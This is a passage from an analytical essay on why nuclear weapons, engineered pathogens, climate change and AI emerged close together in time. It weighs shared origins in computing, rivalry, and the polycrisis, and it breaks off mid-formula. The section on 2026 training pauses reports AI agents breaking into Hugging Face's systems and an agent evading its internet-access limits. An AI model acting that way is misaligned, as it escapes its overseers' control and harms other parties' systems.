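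Researchers then moved on to whole genomes. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, released Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its makers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters, using more than 2,000 specialised chips. That September, researchers at Arc and Stanford University reported that they had used models from the same family to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and their genomes have only about 5,000 letters. Because only about one design in twenty worked, the method still requires a lot of laboratory work. But nobody could have done this without the methods and hardware behind modern AI, so the link between AI and the arrival of this capability in the 2020s is strong.

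Nuclear weapons research is also connected to biology, though less closely. The physicist George Gamow used the Los Alamos MANIAC for early research on genetics, and the Princeton machine was used for mathematical biology after its work on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos became the first home of GenBank, the US public database of DNA sequences, in 1982. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the bomb laboratories, helped to start the Human Genome Project, partly because it wanted a better way to measure the mutations that radiation causes. This work made DNA easier to read, but gene splicing came from university biochemists, who worked mostly with civilian funding.

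### What fossil-fuelled industry supplied

Fossil fuels gave the other three technologies energy and materials but hardly any ideas. Wartime planners put their uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly because the region's dams could supply a lot of electricity. They also built a large coal-fired power station for one of the plants. In 1955 two more coal-fired stations opened on the Ohio River, mainly to supply a later enrichment plant. The dams show that the electricity did not have to come from coal, so this link is only partial.

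The indirect contribution was larger. Coal and oil powered the steelworks, railways and chemical plants that supplied the bomb programme, and tractors and artificial fertiliser freed people from farm work to become physicists and technicians. Genetics laboratories need plastics, refrigerators and a steady power supply, but these are general industrial inputs that dairies need too.

AI now uses the most energy of the three. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Coal supplied about 30 per cent of their electricity, renewables 27, gas 26 and nuclear power 15. AI accounts for only part of this demand, since data centres also store photographs and process payments. Generating the electricity released about 180 million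 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around half a per cent of all emissions from burning fuel. So although AI depends partly on fossil fuels, it contributed almost nothing to making climate change dangerous.

Computing helped people understand the climate. In 1950 a team that included von Neumann ran the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, and climate models grew out of that work. This affected when people noticed the danger of climate change but not when the danger arrived.

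### Bill Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, gave the best-known argument that several new dangers share a technical root. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this power, combined with advances in physics and genetics, would let people redesign the world. Readers often remember a slightly different claim, that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous together because all three rest on information technology.

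He thought the three were dangerous above all because their products (robots, microbes and nanomachines) could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected the technologies to need no large facilities or rare materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could use them to cause mass destruction.

These are two separate arguments, and only the first bears on timing. A shared property can explain why several inventions are all hard to control, but explaining why they appeared at around the same time requires a shared source or a link between them. Measles and chain letters both spread by copying, for example, but that is no reason to expect them in the same century. Likewise, the runaway growth that Bess finds in all four of his technologies is no reason to expect them to emerge together.

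Joy's claim about a shared source has held up well for biology and AI. He was also roughly right about computing power. A top gaming graphics card of 2025 does about 100 trillion calculations a second, compared with perhaps one to four billion for a good personal computer of 2000. That is a 25,000- to 100,000-fold increase, with several years left before 2030. His prediction of intelligent robots by that date looks much less fanciful now than when he wrote.

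He thought a nanotechnology breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He was also wrong about the facilities AI would need. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, though anyone can copy a finished model if its makers have published it.

Joy's contrast between the military technologies of the twentieth century and the commercial ones of the twenty-first is partly right. Companies do lead in AI, but their technology has a long military past. Joy had reason to know this, because he had once worked for DARPA (formerly ARPA), connecting his version of the Unix operating system to the internet.

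### The economists' version

Computing might be the kind of shared ancestor that economists call a *general-purpose technology*. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this as a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes invention in those industries more rewarding. Steam power, electricity and semiconductors are the usual examples. The technology and the industries that use it also influence each other. Cheaper chips made it worth developing better DNA sequencers and video games, and the people who bought games paid for the graphics chips that AI researchers later used.

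Chips have improved much faster than the economy has grown, so dangers that depend on computing power can arrive closer together than dangers that depend on economic growth. If computing power doubles every two years, a danger that needs a thousand times as much of it as another arrives about 20 years later. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take about 230 years to grow a thousandfold. Computing can therefore explain fairly well why general-purpose AI and AI-designed viruses both appeared in the 2020s.

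Computing can't explain how both nuclear danger and climate change began. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin, using equipment that fitted on a few tables. Computing helped give rise to nuclear danger only if that danger dates from the hydrogen bomb. It did not give rise to climate change, whichever starting date is used. Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide increased, and in 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar argued from weather-station records that the warming had begun.

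Electricity is a better candidate for a common origin. Enrichment plants, computers and laboratories all run on it, and generating it is the largest single source of carbon dioxide emissions. But factories and homes had used electricity for decades before 1945, and it also made harmless technologies such as lifts and cinemas possible. In their modern form, all four dangers needed electricity, but that does little to explain why they arose when they did.

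### Is industrial science too broad a cause?

The remaining common source is industrial science itself, meaning organised research tied to factories, universities and governments that can use the results. It took shape around the 1870s, when German chemical firms and Thomas Edison were setting up research laboratories. Nuclear weapons, gene splicing and AI all clearly came from it. Climate change did too if we date it from the surge in energy use after 1950, which depended on oil refining, cheap cars and electric grids, but not if we date it from the early 1800s, when people were burning coal in steam engines well before anyone had an industrial laboratory.

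The obvious objection is that industrial science also produced aspirin, nylon and the jet engine, so a shared origin there explains nothing particular about the dangerous technologies. Weak connections are also easy to find among almost any set of modern inventions. The Rockefeller Foundation's money, for example, came from oil. In 1940 the foundation paid for a giant cyclotron at Berkeley, and the wartime bomb programme then borrowed its magnet for research on enriching uranium. Warren Weaver, one of the foundation's directors, popularised the term "molecular biology" and funded much of the early work in the field. He was also the man the organisers of the Dartmouth AI workshop approached for a grant. The foundation was therefore connected to all four dangers, but nobody would call it their cause.

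The complaint is only partly fair. Industrial science can explain the dangerous technologies even though it also produced many harmless ones, just as smoking explains lung cancer although most smokers never get it. This explanation can also be tested. If these technologies all came from industrial science, no medieval kingdom should have built anything like these weapons, and the first countries to reach each technology should be those with strong universities and advanced industry. Both predictions hold, but there are few cases and the predictions rely heavily on hindsight.

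Industrial science also makes the dates less surprising. If dangers of this kind could appear only after 1870, the chance that four independent arrivals would fall within eighty years of each other is about one in three, compared with one in ten if they could appear at any time in the industrial era. But like growth, industrial science explains the period and not the particular years. It also doesn't screen the dangers off from each other in Reichenbach's sense, which would require them to be independent once industrial science is taken into account. Even among countries with industrial science, having a hydrogen-bomb programme further advanced computing.

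At least one catastrophe fits poorly with a shared origin in modern science. After 1492, European ships carried smallpox, measles and other diseases to the Americas, and most of the people living there died, by some estimates about a tenth of humanity. This was unintended, and it required ocean travel but no laboratory.

Von Neumann's theory in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) would cover such a case. With both nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change in mind, he attributed the crisis of his time to the growing scale of technology rather than to accidents or human errors. Industry had supplied more energy, better control and faster communication, and each made the other two more effective. Because people still thought and reacted at the same speed as before, they used the extra speed to act over larger areas instead of finishing sooner. For two centuries they always had more room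 to expand. By the 1940s, he thought, their operations had grown to about the size of the earth, so failures could be that size too.

Von Neumann's argument explains how industrial science could make quite different technologies dangerous to everyone at around the same time. It fits nuclear weapons and climate change best, and it fits pathogens fairly well because they now spread through air travel. It fits AI less well, because people worry mainly about what a capable machine might do and only secondarily about how far it can reach. Von Neumann also thought the world was "underorganized", with states too small to manage the forces they had released. Better science would not solve that problem, because it lies with governments.

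## Do rivalry and weak coordination produce the dangers together?

Von Neumann worried that states would manage the dangers poorly. Some later writers go further and argue that competition between states and between companies creates the dangers, so nuclear weapons, climate change and AI share a cause that has more to do with incentives than with physics or computing.

### Two generator functions

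Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, holds the boldest version of this view. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* presents his claim that all the catastrophic risks humans cause are symptoms of two "generator functions", processes that keep producing new dangers however many old ones people deal with. These are win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology, and the spread of complicated systems that consume the complex systems they depend on. He thinks any civilisation that leaves these processes in place will destroy itself.

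He explained the first function in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. Lions and gazelles evolve at about the same rate, so neither gets far ahead. Humans can invent a better weapon or fishing net much faster than their prey or surroundings can adapt. When one group gets ahead with a new tool, its rivals copy and improve it, and they all become more powerful. Each group uses that power to win and pushes some of the harm onto others or nature. Because the planet stays the same size, the damage eventually exceeds what the planet can absorb.

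The competitors may see this coming and still be unable to stop. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, a term that *Metacrisis*, an overview of the subject, says Scott Alexander popularised in a 2014 essay. Suppose there are n countries. A country that pollutes gains g, and every country, including the polluter, loses h. Polluting pays for each country if g is greater than h. If they all pollute, each ends up with g − nh, which is a loss if nh is greater than g. They are therefore trapped whenever

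h < g < nh

If each of 100 countries gains 10 by polluting but does 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself, then each is better off by 9 if it pollutes, whatever the others do. But if they all pollute, each ends up with a net loss of 90. A penalty larger than 9, the gain minus the harm to itself, would remove each country's incentive to pollute, provided somebody had the power to impose it.

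The second function depends on a distinction between complex things, which can repair themselves, and complicated ones, which can't. A burnt forest grows back and a cut heals, but a broken laptop stays broken. As people turn forests into houses and laptops, less of the world can recover from damage. They also take materials from one place and pile up waste in another, returning nothing to the source.

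### Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI

The first function describes the nuclear arms race well. The United States built the bomb, the Soviet Union copied it, and each side then needed more and better weapons because the other had them. No outside power could penalise either side, since nobody can safely use force against a country with nuclear weapons. The second function adds little. Industrial societies would suffer badly in a nuclear war because food reaches their cities through supply chains that cannot repair themselves, but this affects how much damage the weapons would do, not why they exist.

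A country that taxes carbon to slow climate change raises its own costs while its rivals' goods stay cheap. Rutt, the interviewer, proposed a tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, with a matching tariff on imports from countries that had no such tax. Schmachtenberger replied that other countries would go on buying the untaxed goods and grow faster, until voters in the taxing country demanded repeal. In 2026 the European Union began to put a similar charge on some imports, including steel and cement, but it starts very low and reaches its full level only in 2034, so it is too early to tell whether Schmachtenberger was right.

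The second function fits climate change best, because people take carbon out of the ground and leave it in the air. Schmachtenberger adds that more efficient machines don't help, since people find new uses for the energy saved. That is probably too strong, because these new uses often cancel only part of the saving.

In AI, a company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a government that gives up AI weapons may face an enemy that has them. The second function applies only loosely. Banks and power grids that rely on AI may become harder to run without it, but the fear of losing control of a very capable machine doesn't depend on that reliance.

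So only the first function extends to all three dangers. Schmachtenberger's claim to have found the source of every human-made risk is also unproven. On The Jim Rutt Show, he spoke of three functions and said that one could prove the list complete, but that the proof would take longer than they had. His functions are so broad that almost any danger could probably be made to fit one of them.

He calls the situation the "metacrisis". Unlike a polycrisis, in which several crises make one another worse, a metacrisis is a set of crises that supposedly share a root cause. People who use the word disagree about what that cause is. According to *Metacrisis*, two scholars used it in 2011 to blame financial, energy and climate crises on the way society organises innovation. The philosopher Zak Stein blames education, broadly meaning how one generation passes its culture to the next, and others blame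 liberalism or the loss of spiritual life. Because people start from much the same list of crises and arrive at such different causes, the list seems to be weak evidence for any one of them.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, and notes that a technology cannot be uninvented.

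Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes. The world has no dependable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false.

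He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The matches in the last column below are loose because he deliberately made his examples worse than the real dangers.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Nearest real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Engineered pathogens |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reason to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Nuclear weapons, and perhaps AI |
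| 2b | Many people each do a little damage | Warming of 15 or 20°C | Climate change |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | None clearly |

Types 2a and 2b are both multipolar traps, one with a few powerful players and the other with billions of weak ones. Types 1 and 0 are not. In Type 1, the danger comes from a handful of people who want destruction, and they need not be competing with anyone. Bostrom defines Type 0 so that even perfectly coordinated people would have gone ahead, because they had miscalculated. He illustrates such a miscalculation with the Castle Bravo hydrogen-bomb test of 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If Type 0 vulnerabilities are possible, Schmachtenberger's first function cannot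 cover every human-made risk.

Rivalry can still make accidents more likely. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first.

In the urn metaphor, weak coordination affects whether a ball destroys the people who draw it, but doesn't by itself affect when they draw it. The argument from rivalry tends to conflate the two. A world with an excellent government could discover nuclear fission in the same year as ours and then keep everyone from building a bomb. To explain why several dangerous balls came out in quick succession, one would have to show that people were drawing faster or that the balls were connected. Bostrom allows for both in a refined version of the metaphor,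 where a crowd of prospectors grabs at the urn in hope of "gold and glory", and strings tie some balls together so that pulling one out drags others along.

Climate change is a partial exception, because the danger came from how people used an old technology. Even here, coordination failed fairly late. When governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, about half of all fossil emissions to date had already been released. Before then, most governments were barely trying to agree on limits, and a single world government might well have burned as much coal.

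### Kemp's agents of doom

In an interview reproduced in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups": the military-industrial complex, the fossil-fuel industry and big technology companies. He thinks it is wrong to blame humanity in general. In extracts from his book in the blog post *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), he calls such organisations "Agents of Doom" and urges readers not to work for them.

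*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) traces such rivalry far back in history. It uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of him, Kemp names three conditions that let Goliaths grow: resources that rulers can seize and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. One aggressive state then pushes its neighbours to arm themselves and submit to strongmen of their own. Kemp sees the same pattern today, with data and fossil fuels replacing grain, and hydrogen bombs replacing bronze swords.

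Kemp's claim about small groups is right about nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess, and about the most advanced AI, which only a few companies can afford to train. It is much less convincing for climate change. A few firms and states extract most of the fuel, and some of them have lobbied hard against limits, but billions of people burn it because it is useful to them. Bostrom guesses that if an action saved each person even 1 per cent of their income, half the world might take it even though the combined effect would devastate civilisation. Kemp's account fits engineered pathogens worst, since the main worry is that a small laboratory with little money could one day make one.

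Kemp thinks ordinary people would have chosen better. According to Wismayer, he is almost certain that 100 randomly chosen Americans would have refused to allow the 1945 Trinity test if asked after Germany's defeat, when some physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere. That seems doubtful, because Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. A group that heard the physicists' calculations would also have learned that the atmosphere was very unlikely to burn.

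### Rivalry is much older than the dangers

All three writers face the objection that competition can't explain why the dangers appeared when they did, because people have competed violently for a very long time. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, archaeologists found 64 skeletons more than 13,000 years old, and at least 38 showed signs of a violent death. Kemp thinks such violence was rare before states, but his Goliaths still go back some 5,000 years, to the first kings of Egypt. If rivalry alone produced dangers at a steady rate over those 5,000 years, the chance of four falling within 80 years of each other would be about 1 in 62,000.

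Schmachtenberger can answer that he blames rivalry multiplied by technology, not rivalry alone, and technology has grown enormously. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, which the wiki entry *vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes. He argued that war was ancient but atomic weapons had made it intolerable, so "it is not enough to make war rare". This is a good explanation of why rivalry has become so dangerous. But if rivalry has stayed level while technology has grown, the timing of the dangers depends on technology, and rivalry doesn't explain why they appeared together.

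Rivalry has not been entirely constant, though. In the twentieth century, states began to compete by funding science on a huge scale, and the first electronic computers came partly out of that effort. This kind of rivalry is recent enough to have affected when AI and the other dangers emerged. Relatedly, Kemp says that the large cuts in nuclear stockpiles since the 1980s did not stop new arms races over algorithms and drones. As long as states keep competing, they move on to the next technology.

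### How much rivalry can move a date

The Manhattan Project shows how strong the effect can be. In 1933, after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As Bostrom recounts, Szilard first tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject, and later joined Albert Einstein in warning President Roosevelt. The government responded by building the bomb as fast as possible. The Trinity test came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission in December 1938. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but kept working after Germany surrendered. The fear of a race was enough to drive the project, even though the German army had given up hope by 1942 of getting a bomb in time for the war.

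Four years after Trinity, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks it would have taken only a year or two longer without its spies. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Because of the Soviet test, President Truman overruled them three months later, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

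But rivalry can speed up a technology only once it is within reach. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because Japan had announced a plan to build intelligent computers, and spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years. Both countries wanted machine intelligence badly, but neither got it because computers were too slow and nobody had the right methods or enough data. When faster computers, better methods and more data arrived in the 2010s, companies and governments started racing in earnest.

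Even when rivalry brings dangers forward, it does not necessarily bring them closer together. Suppose science makes one danger feasible in 1940 and another in 2000, and each would take 40 years to develop in peacetime. They would arrive in 1980 and 2040. If rivalry cuts both delays to five years, they arrive in 1945 and 2005, still 60 years apart. If rivalry speeds up the first danger more than the second, the gap grows. This may have happened with the hydrogen bomb. If the Cold War had not rushed it, the bomb might have come in, say, 1962 instead of 1952, which would have put it ten years closer to the AI of the 2020s.

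Rivalry brings all the dangers closer together in time only if it speeds up technology in general. In the growth model, the gap between a danger and one that needs ten times as much capability is 115 years at 2 per cent growth and 77 years at 3 per cent. If military competition accounted for that extra percentage point, it would have brought these two dangers 38 years closer together. Governments at war paid for radar, computers and jet engines, but they also killed many young scientists and destroyed factories, and nobody knows how much military competition contributed to growth overall.

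### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the clearest evidence that competition does not make disaster inevitable. If it did, nobody could hold back a profitable or militarily useful technology for long. Companies made CFCs for refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. CFC production was a typical multipolar trap, because each producer kept its profits while everyone shared the damage.

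Governments largely solved the problem of ozone depletion without giving up competition. They agreed to penalise countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty by restricting trade with them, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals listed in the treaty. When emissions of one banned gas rose again in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. This record counts against Schmachtenberger's claim to Rutt that governments which regulate markets could not solve such problems even in principle.

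Ozone was an easy case, though, because chemical companies had substitutes ready or nearly ready, few firms made the gases, and no army needed them. Biological weapons were a harder test. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

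The convention has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. In terms of the trap, the Soviet government expected a military gain and no penalty. This is stronger evidence for Schmachtenberger than the ozone treaty is against him, because pathogens can kill on the scale he has in mind. Yet the United States did end its biological weapons programme, and most other countries never started one. Bostrom thinks halting all technological development is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, but that people can sensibly slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

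### The pauses of 2026

AI companies provided a new test in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

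These companies held back even though it harmed them somewhat, which a strict believer in multipolar traps would not expect. But they did so after their own systems had misbehaved, when carrying on might have harmed them more. Not all their rivals waited. Within days of OpenAI's September pause, Google announced a new top model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is very close to the reasoning Schmachtenberger would expect from a company in a trap.

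On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had earlier argued that nobody could stop AI or slow it much, but he now proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that the industry needed no general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

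The formula for the trap would predict the order in which they agreed. A company gives up little by letting evaluators in, so g is small and a promise may be enough. But it could lose the lead by slowing down, so it would probably need to know that its rivals faced a penalty for going ahead.

As of early October 2026, no government has supplied one. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected slowing AI development. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. This agreement could lead to something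 like the early ozone negotiations, but neither country has accepted a limit so far.

Restraint of this kind may well reduce the harm AI does, but it can hardly change how close together the dangers arrived. The pauses have lasted weeks, while the gaps between the dangers are decades long, and the companies paused only after their systems had proved able to break into other people's computers.

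## Do the dangers bring one another on?

One danger might hasten another, which would bring them closer together in time even if they had no common origin. Most writing on how global dangers affect each other is about the *polycrisis*, a set of crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. The word dates from 1999, but the historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022.

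### Is the pile-up a coincidence?

In a 2022 New York Times article, *What Happens When a Cascade of Crises Collide?*, Homer-Dixon and Rockström considered the combination of Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, extreme weather, inflation and spreading authoritarianism, and called the likelihood that it was a coincidence "vanishingly small". Homer-Dixon directs the Cascade Institute in Canada, which studies how crises interact, and Rockström is a director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany.

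As evidence, they note that hunger, displacement, authoritarian rule and violent conflict had all increased over the previous decade. They also note that average life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to about 71 in 2021, the first fall since the United Nations began compiling the figures in 1950. They particularly blame high levels of consumption and pollution, which are making natural systems less resilient, and closer connections between economies, which spread trouble further and faster.

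But they give no calculation. Later in the same article they say that hidden links "may be" pushing many risks to a critical point together, but that "we don't really know", because most experts study only one kind of risk. This doubt is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that the crises are connected. The trends don't prove a connection either, since things can rise together for unrelated reasons, as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain did. And the fall in life expectancy was mostly due to the pandemic itself, so it hardly counts as a separate sign of trouble.

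The likelihood of the coincidence depends heavily on how people choose the crises. Suppose that each kind of crisis is under way in a quarter of all years, independently of the others. If someone names five kinds in advance, all five will coincide in about one year in a thousand. But nobody named them in advance. Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, found 24 main kinds of crisis in academic writing on the subject. With 24 to choose from, five or more would be under way in about 75 per cent of years. The figure of a quarter is illustrative, but nobody can call the coincidence vanishingly unlikely without estimating how often each kind of crisis is under way.

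### Stresses, dominoes and feedbacks

A better argument for a connection would show how one crisis leads to another. Polycrisis researchers usually explain a crisis as the result of slow stresses and a sudden trigger. The stresses weaken a system over years, until an event it could once have absorbed pushes it out of its normal state. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, banks had bought large amounts of obscure securities tied to overpriced houses and become heavily exposed to one another. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers then set off a chain of defaults.

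Crises in different systems can connect through common stresses, domino effects or feedbacks. A common stress weakens several systems at once, as an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. In a domino effect, trouble in one system sets off trouble in another. For instance, warming might drive wild animals into closer contact with people, and a virus that crossed over could start a pandemic. In a feedback, a crisis has effects that make it worse. Homer-Dixon and Rockström suggest that warming slows growth in poor countries and widens inequality, and that this encourages political extremism, making it harder for governments to agree on cutting emissions.

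Some researchers compare the dangers to metronomes on a sliding platform. The metronomes start out of step, but each swing moves the platform, which nudges the other metronomes, and they soon tick together. The comparison shows that things can synchronise through a link that nobody notices. But wars and pandemics, unlike metronomes, have no regular rhythm to synchronise.

A common stress causes several crises at once, whereas in domino effects and feedbacks one crisis causes another. Even proof that today's crises are connected would not show which of these explanations was right. The difference matters in practice because breaking the link between two crises does not remove a stress that weakens both.

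### Two critics and a review

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an "illusion" and said people were just seeing "history happening". The Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman complained that the word seemed to mean only that many bad things were going on at once and could affect one another.

Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood, in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, accept that crises have converged before, as in the energy and economic shocks of the 1970s. But they think today's crises are more numerous and varied, and that the underlying risks are growing at an accelerating rate and increasingly striking at the same time. Climate change is their main example. The world was about 0.75°C warmer in 2000 than around 1900, and about 1.2°C warmer when they wrote. They expect warming of 0.27°C per decade between 2010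 and 2040, compared with 0.18°C between 1970 and 2010. They also list outbreaks of diseases that people caught from animals, including HIV four decades ago, SARS in 2002, Covid-19 in 2019 and, most recently, monkeypox and Marburg virus.

The climate figures are a good answer to Ferguson, because no earlier generation changed the atmosphere this much. But they show that one risk is new and growing, not that several are synchronised. The list of outbreaks is weaker evidence, because it starts too late to include the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, each of which killed around a million people or more, and because doctors now detect small outbreaks that they would once have missed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think warming is making such outbreaks more likely, but their claim that extreme weather and pandemics will increasingly strike together is a forecast about the coming decades.

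Rachman's complaint is about the concept, and researchers could answer it by measuring how strongly crises affect one another. Rakowski and colleagues looked for such work. They searched for 41 terms with similar meanings, screened the 2,299 publications they found, searched separately for books, and ended with 59 works that analysed at least three global crises. Most of these described the connections in words, and only one was based on a mathematical model of how the parts of the system affect each other over time. Thirty works named causes of the polycrisis, but most of these causes came from the authors' interpretations rather than systematic analysis.

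The review also found signs of recency bias. Writers tended to add the financial crisis after 2008, pandemics after Covid-19 and food markets after Russia invaded Ukraine. Around 1970, the Club of Rome, an international group of thinkers, listed 49 problems facing humanity. The list did not mention climate change, which is now the crisis that writers on the subject mention most. Rakowski and colleagues still conclude that global crises are interdependent and reinforce each other. That is plausible for many pairs of crises, but their review mostly shows that researchers agree about it, and they selected works that already took the idea seriously.

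One crisis can also weaken another. Covid-19, for example, briefly cut greenhouse gas emissions because people travelled less. A fair test would count these cases too and weigh them against the harmful links.

### Old troubles and new dangers

Even if the polycrisis researchers are entirely right, they have mostly explained why crises happen at the same time. Many of those crises, such as wars, inflation and epidemics, were already possible thousands of years ago. If they happen together more often now, that is a reason to worry about the next few years, but it doesn't explain why several new ways for humanity to cripple itself first became possible in the same period.

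Of the four dangers, only climate change has its own entry among the 24 kinds of crisis in the review. AI falls under a broader "technology crisis", which few of the reviewed works discuss, and nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have no entry at all.

Still, the idea of a domino effect can apply to arrival dates. With four dangers, there are twelve ways for one to hasten another. If we date each from the first appearance of its technology, half of these are impossible, because a cause must come before its effect. Among the other six, the strongest case is that bomb designers helped early computing, and so AI. Fossil fuels supplied energy for the atomic bomb, gene splicing and AI, but global warming itself did not hasten any of them. A drought might make India and Pakistan more likely to fight a nuclear war, but only because they already have the weapons.

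One danger can also slow another. The bomb programme led to nuclear power, which the International Energy Agency estimated in 2019 had prevented the emission of about 60 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or nearly two years of the world's energy emissions. This delayed climate change slightly.

AI could have a much larger effect, because it might speed up research in general and so bring forward whatever dangers research leads to.

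### A century in a decade

William MacAskill had earlier argued that ours is probably not the most influential time in history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In that decade, people would face new weapons, possible AI takeovers, power grabs and hard decisions in rapid succession.

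MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from how fast research effort grows. The number of human researchers grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the computing power used to train notable AI models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms made training about three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied effective training power more than tenfold a year. The computing power for running models was also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used all these gains to run more copies of equally capable models, the number of copies could grow about 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

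While AI does little of the world's research, growth in AI research barely affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists combined, total research effort would start to grow almost as fast as AI research does.

More research doesn't bring a proportional amount of progress, so they use a standard economic formula with two kinds of diminishing returns:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

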